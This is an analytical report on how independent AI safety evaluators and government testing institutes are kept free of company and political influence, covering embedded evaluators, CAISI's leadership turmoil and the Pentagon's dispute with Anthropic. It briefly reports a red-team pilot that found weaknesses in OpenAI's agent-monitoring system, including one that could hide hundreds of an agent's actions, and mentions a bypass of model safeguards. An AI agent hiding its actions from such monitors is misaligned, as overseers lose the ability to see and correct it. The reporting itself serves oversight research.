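The best-documented conditions are those placed on Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister whose government founded UK AISI, when he became a part-time adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs at the time told him not to lobby the British government for either company, or advise on bids for its contracts, until two years after he left office, a period that ended in July 2026. He said he would give his pay to charity. Tomek Korbak's move from UK AISI to OpenAI had no published conditions, but departments do not routinely publish decisions about staff at his level.

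These cases show that companies value government experience. None includes evidence that an official softened a judgement before joining a company, but an outsider could hardly detect this because the institutes publish only part of their work.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Embedded evaluators bring expertise to the company without changing employers, so vesting and cooling-off periods matter less. But they depend on the company in a different way, because it decides whom to let in and what they may see.

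Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both promised outside evaluators editorial independence in September 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of them said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

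The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were more generous than that account suggests. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the exceptions as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

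Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. This protection is useful because readers can at least learn that METR objects.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also barred the evaluators from owning shares in the company or depending on it financially. The team cannot share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. The ban on owning shares is stricter than Section 208, which lets an official keep her shares if she recuses herself.

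The most serious gap in what Anthropic shares with METR is model architecture, given the warnings by Korbak and Balesni at OpenAI about designs that hide a model's reasoning. Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes warrant it. METR's access to this information therefore depends on Anthropic's judgment of its importance.

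METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Infobae describes a lower tier of organisations, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, that do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier can publish without approval but do not have the same access as an employee.

### What OpenAI allowed and withheld

OpenAI's arrangements with METR were strict at first but became less restrictive during 2026. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Readers cannot tell what the company would have blocked under that rule, even if the evaluator is entirely honest.

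From 21 July to 11 August, one METR researcher and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documents and could speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and kept their devices on the premises. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators had agreed not to disclose the redactions independently. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

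The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was shorter, with six days on site, but more open about its limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a research organisation, is to check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is to help monitor training.

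| Arrangement in 2026 | Evaluators | Length | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI monitoring pilot | 2 | Three weeks | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose it |
| OpenAI Hugging Face inquiry | 3 | Six days on site | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators noted important cases |
| Anthropic and METR | 6 | Ongoing | Redactions in fixed categories, which METR may criticise |
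| OpenAI and Apollo | 6 | Four months | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Apollo may explain their effect |

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

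The assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack, and OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may interview. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

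The critics are right that these terms do not provide the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. The agreements still appear to have value, because OpenAI is giving outsiders unreleased models, training data and monitoring records that no law requires it to share. METR's part covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrow subject but probably a revealing one.

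### Who can end the access

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom banking regulators place inside large banks. The two jobs have the same purpose, but unlike a bank, an AI company can send its evaluators away, as the Associated Press notes. Nothing in the terms either company has announced appears to prevent this. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of rotating examiners, and he doubts that six people can audit a company like Anthropic.

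METR's finances give it some protection from pressure by AI companies. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, roughly seven times CAISI's annual budget, and has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It could survive financially without a company's goodwill, but it would lose the access that makes its work distinctive.

METR has been willing to take that risk. Its reviewers wrote in May 2026, in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that they did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the best access it had given any evaluator. One case cannot rule out subtler deference, such as milder wording or a postponed question, but this one is hard to reconcile with the idea that METR must please Anthropic to get access.

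Goodfire's position is more awkward. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI will be the company's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. An evaluator's staff can recuse themselves from judging a future employer, but when that company might buy the whole organisation, all their colleagues have the same conflict.

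Ryan Greenblatt, who campaigned against opaque architectures and also worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, had a non-financial conflict of interest. According to Mikita Balesni, OpenAI's investigators later named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, which he denies. Hindustan Times reports that METR has since hired him.

A company can reasonably worry about an assessor who publicly campaigns on a question he is assessing. But the people who understand that question best have usually formed a view of it, and METR gained a researcher who had already spent days examining OpenAI's records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases each member of an assessor's team needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI could use this power to keep out a suspected leaker or a persistent critic, and if it excluded Greenblatt, outsiders could not tell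 which reason it had. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has tried to exclude him.

### Evidence from other regulators

People who defend movement between AI companies and their overseers argue that overseers cannot get the necessary expertise any other way. Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving had both worked at AI companies before they helped lead UK AISI, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. Defenders also argue that a lifetime ban on returning to companies would deter recruits. Critics argue that people who share a career path come to share assumptions, and that a tester who wants a company job will avoid antagonizing potential employers. Researchers have tested parts of both claims in other fields.

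In a 2018 study of American patent examiners, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms they might have wanted to join. The extra patents were of lower quality, judged by how often later patents cited them.

Ed deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. In 2015 they reported that lawyers who later took private-sector jobs generally enforced the law more aggressively, apparently because being tough showed their skill. However, some smaller groups in the data showed signs of favouritism.

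Credit rating agencies are closer to embedded evaluators, because they are private and the companies they rate usually choose and pay them. In a 2016 paper, Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia compared analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same firms. They found that analysts inflated their ratings of future employers before changing jobs, but not their ratings of other firms.

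The difference seems to depend on what impresses the next employer. Like the trial lawyers, a red-team member shows her ability each time she breaks a model's safeguards, so her ambition probably makes her a tougher tester. Someone who decides whether a company's safety case is good enough is more like the rating analyst, because her skill is harder to see and a favourable judgement is worth a great deal to the company. Conflict rules should therefore focus more on reviewers of safety cases than on people who attack models, although the same person may do both.

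These effects will not be the same size among AI evaluators. Patent examiners decide thousands of applications, and their decisions have legal force. CAISI and UK AISI produce far fewer assessments and cannot block a release. A biased tester can therefore do less harm there, but with so few assessments, nobody could run the same statistical test on AI evaluators for many years.

The American rule for senior bank examiners is a possible compromise. For one year after leaving, they may not take a paid job at any bank for which they had continuing responsibility during at least two months of their final year, but they can join other banks immediately. A similar rule would bar METR's six evaluators at Anthropic from taking jobs there for a year after leaving METR. They could still join OpenAI, although Anthropic might object more to their joining a competitor. The rule would work badly at UK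 AISI, where the transparency team studies models from several companies, because a year's ban on all of them would bar its members from most of the industry.

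## Political control of government testing institutes

Rules on shareholdings and future jobs protect government testers' judgement from the companies they test, but not from the government itself. CAISI and UK AISI are both ordinary parts of the executive, so officials can shape their work without changing any findings.

### What officials can change

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. Congress had not written the institute's duties into law or given its director a fixed term, so the next administration could change the duties and replace the director.

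| Power | Who holds it at CAISI | How it can affect testing |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Commerce Department, under the president | Specialists learn which backgrounds are unwelcome |
| Budget | Congress and the department | Fewer testers and less computing power |
| Mandate | The president and the Commerce Secretary | Some dangers drop out of the test programme |
| Permission to publish | The department and, by unnamed accounts, the White House | Outsiders cannot check a finding or learn that it exists |
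| Reporting line | The department and, by unnamed accounts, the White House | Someone with a stake in the result may hear it first |
| Access to models | The companies, which a government can press | A test starts late or never happens |

All these powers have legitimate uses. Voters elect governments partly to set priorities, and a testing institute should not publish the steps a model used to help design a pathogen. But outsiders often cannot tell a legitimate use from an abusive one. For example, they do not know whether an official is holding back a report to give engineers time to fix a fault or to spare a company embarrassment. Regular publication makes other interference easier to notice, because readers can see when an institute stops reporting on a subject.

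### The objections to Paul Christiano

The earliest known dispute over an appointment to the US AI Safety Institute involved staff at its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing unnamed sources, reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and helped develop the method companies use to train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. He had also estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover that killed many or most people.

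The objectors reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work, would damage NIST's reputation for objectivity. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, appointed him head of AI safety the next month anyway. No resignation over the appointment appears to have become public.

NIST depends on its reputation for impartiality because companies mostly follow its standards by choice. But Christiano's critics objected to his opinions and associations, and many of the few thousand people who work on these risks hold similar opinions. If the institute had excluded them all, it would have struggled to find anyone qualified. It could answer suspicions of bias better by publishing its methods, so that people who disagreed with Christiano could repeat the tests.

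### The 2025 cuts and the new mandate

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AI Safety Institute, left the following month. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the American delegation to that month's AI summit in Paris would include no institute staff.

Axios and Bloomberg then reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who had little legal protection because they were new to their posts. The institute had done most of its hiring in the previous year, so it stood to lose a far larger share of its staff than older parts of NIST. The cuts NIST made in March were much smaller than the reported plan. There is no public count of how many people the institute lost.

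Also in March, WIRED reported that NIST had changed its agreement with the institute's research partners, a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. The earlier version listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members. The new one omitted all three, dropped work on labelling AI-generated content, and asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". WIRED could quote the wording, so the change is easier to establish than most of the later disputes. Its effect is less clear, as no partner appears to have said publicly that it abandoned a project.

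In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes his complaint that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Lutnick nevertheless kept national security as a reason for testing. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, the centre says it studies "demonstrable risks", including hostile actors using models to develop chemical or biological weapons, or tampering with the data used to train American systems.

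The new mandate therefore left much of the most serious testing in place. Specialists in cyberattacks could continue similar work under the new name, but the mandate no longer covered work on fairness. Britain narrowed its institute's work in a similar way in February 2025, when ministers renamed it and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

### Collin Burns's removal

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI. Kelly had come to the job from economic policy, but Burns was an alignment researcher. He was first author of a paper by OpenAI's Superalignment team on an experiment in which GPT-4 learned from a weaker model, and he then worked at Anthropic.

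The Washington Post reported that the White House pushed Burns out after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. The Commerce Department told Mitchell that it had selected Chris Fall instead. Her unnamed sources said the department chose Fall while Burns was still onboarding. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

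These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Burns could have started the job and still been in onboarding. New officials are commonly still completing paperwork after four days. Mitchell's article originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, but a note at the end says this wording was removed. The Associated Press later described the director as "hired and then fired within days".

The main disagreement is about who made the decision and why. The department gave no reason for changing its mind. The people who chose Burns almost certainly knew he had worked at Anthropic, so his time there explains the reversal only if someone who had not approved the choice then objected. This makes the Post's account more convincing. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, although not every agency avoided the company. Mitchell cites an Axios report that the National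 Security Agency was using Anthropic's new model, Mythos Preview.

A reasonable objection to appointing Burns was that the federal impartiality rule would normally have barred him from working on matters involving Anthropic for a year, and Anthropic made some of the most important models CAISI had to test. But the department could have authorised him to take part or given those decisions to a deputy, and it does not appear to have cited the rule.

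The episode made a government job look riskier to other specialists. A company researcher might give up her unvested shares for two years of public service, but not for a job that could end after four days. If the White House disqualified people for having worked at Anthropic, it would rule out a large part of the field, since Anthropic employed nearly a third of the safety staff in Glass.ai's count. Nobody has yet shown that a particular candidate turned CAISI down because of what happened to Burns.

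### Chris Fall's three months

Fall was a science administrator who had worked at the Office of Naval Research, the Energy Department and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He had most recently advised the deputy commerce secretary, so the department was replacing an outsider with someone it already knew.

CAISI gained access to more models soon after he arrived. In May it announced agreements to test companies' models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By July it was working with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. The companies were evidently still willing to cooperate after Burns's removal.

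Fall resigned on 20 July. Mitchell's *SCOOP* first reported the resignation, citing two unnamed sources, and the Commerce Department confirmed it without giving a reason. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a department official said that the appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, NIST's director, had spent several weeks reviewing candidates. That may be true, but in April the department had announced Fall as "the next Director" without mentioning a time limit, and Raman had taken office only on 30 June.

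Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts Fall as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, but names only Fall and Burns. Including Kelly would bring the total to three, but over about 17 months.

Raman became acting director, and the department expected to name a permanent one "in the coming weeks". It had not done so by 8 November, 16 weeks later, and appears not to have done so by early December. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, which employs thousands of people. He can keep CAISI's tests going, but he has less time than a full-time director to recruit specialists or argue with the White House on their behalf.

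### The halt in publication

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the pause was to last while the government carried out Trump's 2 June executive order on AI, and describes a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models. Five months later the Associated Press found that CAISI had still not resumed publishing the reports.

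The Associated Press dates the questions from Congress to August, but Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, had already written to the White House about the matter on 26 June. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) is addressed to Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. Budd evidently thought they could lift the restriction, even though CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

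Senator Budd argued for publication on grounds of competitiveness, saying that research by CAISI's experts helps the American companies that build models and the people who design tests for them (Senator Budd's office, 2026). This argument is useful with an administration that wants to win a technological race, and it does not require the reader to be worried about AI.

Secrecy is easiest to defend when a test reveals a fault that attackers could use, or when a company has shared an unreleased model in confidence. It is harder to defend for Chinese models that anyone can download. NDTV notes that CAISI had published assessments of two such models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, although it had revealed little about how it tests models in general. Officials could have withheld dangerous details and let CAISI keep publishing these assessments.

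The halt also left companies free to describe CAISI's work themselves. When the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models in the summer, Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may well have thought so, but the public heard this from the company they had tested, without a CAISI report to show what they had tried or what reservations they had.

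In August the White House showed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others a framework for evaluating new models but declined to publish it. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who objected to "secret, voluntary rules", and could not establish whether the administration was protecting national security or avoiding outside criticism. CAISI has a role in the framework, so outsiders could not see its test results or the rules it tested under.

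CAISI was also missing from the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a White House programme launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV treats this as a sign that officials had sidelined the centre. This is weak evidence, because the Commerce Department was on the list and could have involved CAISI without naming it. Still, the White House gave CAISI no public role, even though its job includes testing how well AI systems find such vulnerabilities.

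### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays the details, which came from a White House official and a senior Commerce Department official, both unnamed. The White House official said problems coordinating with the department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

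According to the same report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If so, the White House would have begun helping to run the centre in about April, the month Burns was removed, with the Commerce Secretary's agreement. This would also explain why Budd wrote to those two men.

In November, two former officials described an informal reporting line to the Associated Press, which is consistent with The Information's report. The two reports rely on different kinds of sources, so together they make a closer White House role quite likely. They don't make clear whether the three officials have moved, or whether they need White House approval before they finish an assessment or only brief the White House afterwards. Briefing the White House afterwards would be much less worrying.

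An informal arrangement also depends heavily on who holds the job. In November the administration replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* cites an unnamed person who said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Cairncross had sometimes clashed with other officials and with the industry over how to increase oversight of AI models. Within weeks, CAISI's staff had lost one of the two people they were reportedly going to answer to, and no public document shows whether Davies inherited the role.

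### American control over British tests

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of American organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing. British officials told the Financial Times that the decision pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

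Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the American government had reviewed them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

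The request came from Cairncross's office. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that, according to the senior official, the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. This reasoning makes some sense for models that can find unknown software faults, since each tester with access is another possible source of a leak.

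The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That seems inconsistent with UK AISI's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, unless American testers had gone first. Testing in that order can still do harm if time is short. If a company allows four weeks for outside tests and the American review takes three, the British team has one week to find faults and the company has almost no time to fix them.

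The White House's request was not binding, but the companies had reason to take it seriously because in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its latest models. UK AISI had no power to insist on access.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. American companies could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. The restriction may have begun before Politico's story. Anthropic has not said whether the request was why it withheld Mythos 5.1.

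That month Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The request had reportedly gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so testing of Google's model does not by itself show that those two had restored access. British ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access by the institute. Narayan was confident about testing the newest models but, according to The Indian Express, cautioned that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

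The dispute shows that a foreign government can cut off even a well-funded institute's access to models. More money from the British Treasury would not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1. Extra money could pay for work that does not need permission, such as testing open-weight models or researching testing methods, but ministers would not learn from that work what an unreleased American model can do.

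British politicians also have difficulty overseeing the institute. On 7 September the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that almost two months after it requested a meeting in July, the meeting had not been confirmed. The institute had then proposed a date when members would be away. Later that month, de Zoete explained the position on Mythos 5.1 in a letter to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne. Legislative scrutiny can therefore make facts about a testing institute public, even when the committee has no power over its tests.

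### Whether closeness to the president helps

People who favour a closer link to the president argue that testing has little value if decision-makers ignore it. CAISI's tests of Anthropic's safeguards support this argument, because they took place while the government was deciding whether to let the company's models back on the market. A director with direct access to the White House might also obtain computing power or settle a dispute between agencies more quickly than one who must go through NIST and the Commerce Department.

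Britain provides some evidence for the financial argument. The taskforce that became UK AISI was well funded from the start, and its chair reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The institute still has a link to the prime minister through its chief technology officer and continues to publish, so closeness to a head of government does not necessarily stop an institute from publishing.

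American officials have more to lose from an unfavourable finding than British officials do. Britain is not home to any of the leading AI developers, while the Trump administration has made American dominance in AI a central aim. Amos Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter requiring executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this approach overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. If he is right, closer contact with the White House would give CAISI more influence, but over a narrower range of risks.

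The promised benefits have been slow to arrive. In November, about seven months after Lutnick reportedly invited the White House to share in managing CAISI, the centre still had a $10 million annual allocation and no permanent director. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that a company can want a stronger government tester, perhaps because an official test reassures customers. But support from a company that CAISI tests cannot make the centre more independent.

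Some of the harm to CAISI is visible. It has stopped publishing and has lost two directors since April, and the Associated Press reports other departures without giving a number. The halt in publishing is well documented, but the claim that administration officials ordered it depends on unnamed sources. There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a finding, told testers to reach a particular conclusion or removed a researcher for an unwelcome result. There are also no published figures for applications or resignations that would show how much harder hiring has become.

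No altered finding is known, but that is only mildly reassuring while CAISI publishes no findings. Staff who saw a finding altered could tell Congress or an inspector general, and federal law would protect many such disclosures, but it is easier to guess who spoke on a small team. The two former officials asked the Associated Press for anonymity to spare current staff any repercussions. They evidently thought retaliation was possible, though they did not report a case of it.

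A legal duty to publish would probably protect a testing institute's findings better than a fixed term for its director. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, who led the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after it released weak employment figures, even though she was serving a four-year term. The bureau continued to publish under an acting head. It releases its figures on a calendar announced in advance, so a missing report would have been obvious. CAISI has no such calendar, so it could stop publishing without missing a deadline.

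Outsiders could also compare two governments' results. The American and British institutes have run joint tests before. If they examined the same model and published separately, Congress could ask about any large unexplained difference. That would require American officials to let CAISI publish again and not to interfere with the British institute's access.

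## Political and legal pressure on researchers outside government

Officials can redirect CAISI's staff but not a researcher at Anthropic or a three-person nonprofit, so they use less direct methods to put pressure on researchers outside government. Companies that want to answer their critics also use these methods. This pressure has fallen far more on companies and organisations than on individual researchers.

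| Method | Who used it | Against whom | Stated ground | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public denunciation | David Sacks, President Trump, Pete Hegseth | Anthropic and its leaders | Scaremongering, later obstructing the military | No known change in Anthropic's research |
| Loss of contracts | Trump and the Pentagon | Anthropic | Refusal to allow all lawful uses of its models | One court blocked the wider ban, another upheld the Pentagon's |
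| Export controls | Commerce Department | Anthropic | A security flaw | Two models offline for about three weeks |
| Subpoenas | OpenAI | At least seven nonprofits, and some of their staff | Possible links to Elon Musk | Legal work and, by one account, lost insurance |
| Congressional letters | House science committee, Senator Ted Cruz | NIST, a British research centre | Fair competition for grants, foreign influence | No known penalty |
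| Campaign spending | Super PACs | Candidates, including authors of AI laws | Opposition to state regulation | No known spending against a researcher |
| Cuts to grants | National Science Foundation | University researchers | Changed priorities | Many grants ended, but AI safety was not a named target |

### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, published an essay about his fear of where AI was heading. Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using fear to bend rules to its own advantage. He also blamed Anthropic for a rush of state AI laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

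Amodei answered a week later. He said Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had supported much of the administration's AI policy. He added that SB 53, the California law the company had backed, exempted developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements.

That exemption is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, but it does not establish Anthropic's motive. A large company can afford to comply with rules that would burden a smaller rival, and a reputation for caution helps Anthropic recruit. Anthropic's support for a law that also applies to it is consistent with either explanation.

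In June 2026 Sacks made almost the opposite complaint, saying the company had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). Both charges could be true, since a company might exaggerate distant dangers and neglect a present one. Both times he attacked the company's conduct, not a particular researcher or research finding.

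### The Pentagon contract and the February order

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It refused to let its Claude models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. After months of private talks, the Pentagon offered new wording that Anthropic said would let officials disregard the two limits "at will".

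On 27 February 2026, the deadline the Pentagon had set, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to remove it from military systems. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to foreign adversaries. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, also report that Trump called the company "Leftwing nut jobs" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the removal.

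Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, whose maximum value was about 0.01 per cent of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation at flotation. The designation was more dangerous because it also barred Pentagon contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic's lawyers said a ban would cost the company billions of dollars in revenue, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label*.

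The administration became divided over Anthropic. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* reports that agencies began testing the company's Mythos model for its cyber capabilities, and that by spring the White House was trying to repair relations. Hegseth did not join that effort and told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company.

### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had made the designation under two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation under the first statute, which covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair hearing. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her conclusion that officials wanted to "make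 a public example out of Anthropic".

Her reasoning relied heavily on the government's own records. The government's whole technical case was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three measures Anthropic was challenging had been taken, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The memo assumed that Anthropic could still reach its models through a back door once the military was using them, a claim the government later abandoned. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

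On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second statute by two to one. This broader law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority held that manipulation need not be malicious. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system using it might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product.

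The two courts split largely because the statutes differ, but they also disagree about motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its public advocacy. That is a plausible reason for one department to drop a supplier, but a weaker explanation for Trump's order to every agency, since most had no part in the contract. Lin's finding of retaliation also covered that order.

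The appeal ruling affects safety work more directly than Trump's insults did. Safety staff routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests. Under the majority's reading, this training can make a product a supply-chain risk if the government wants something the model refuses to do. The ruling applies only to government purchasing, so companies can still train their consumer products as they like. But a company that wants military contracts now has a reason to ask its researchers for fewer restrictions.

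Lin's California judgment still blocks the first designation and the wider ban, but it does not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. A government lawyer said in July that the department meant to finish winding down its use of Claude by 30 September. The second designation remains in force, and contractors may have to identify and report where they use Anthropic's products, and stop using them if the Pentagon tells them to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

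On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November. Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The full court does not appear to have decided by early December.

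### The June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June the Commerce Department took a separate action against Anthropic, on grounds that were at least partly technical. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way to get past the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June.

The next evening Anthropic received an export-control order. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers.

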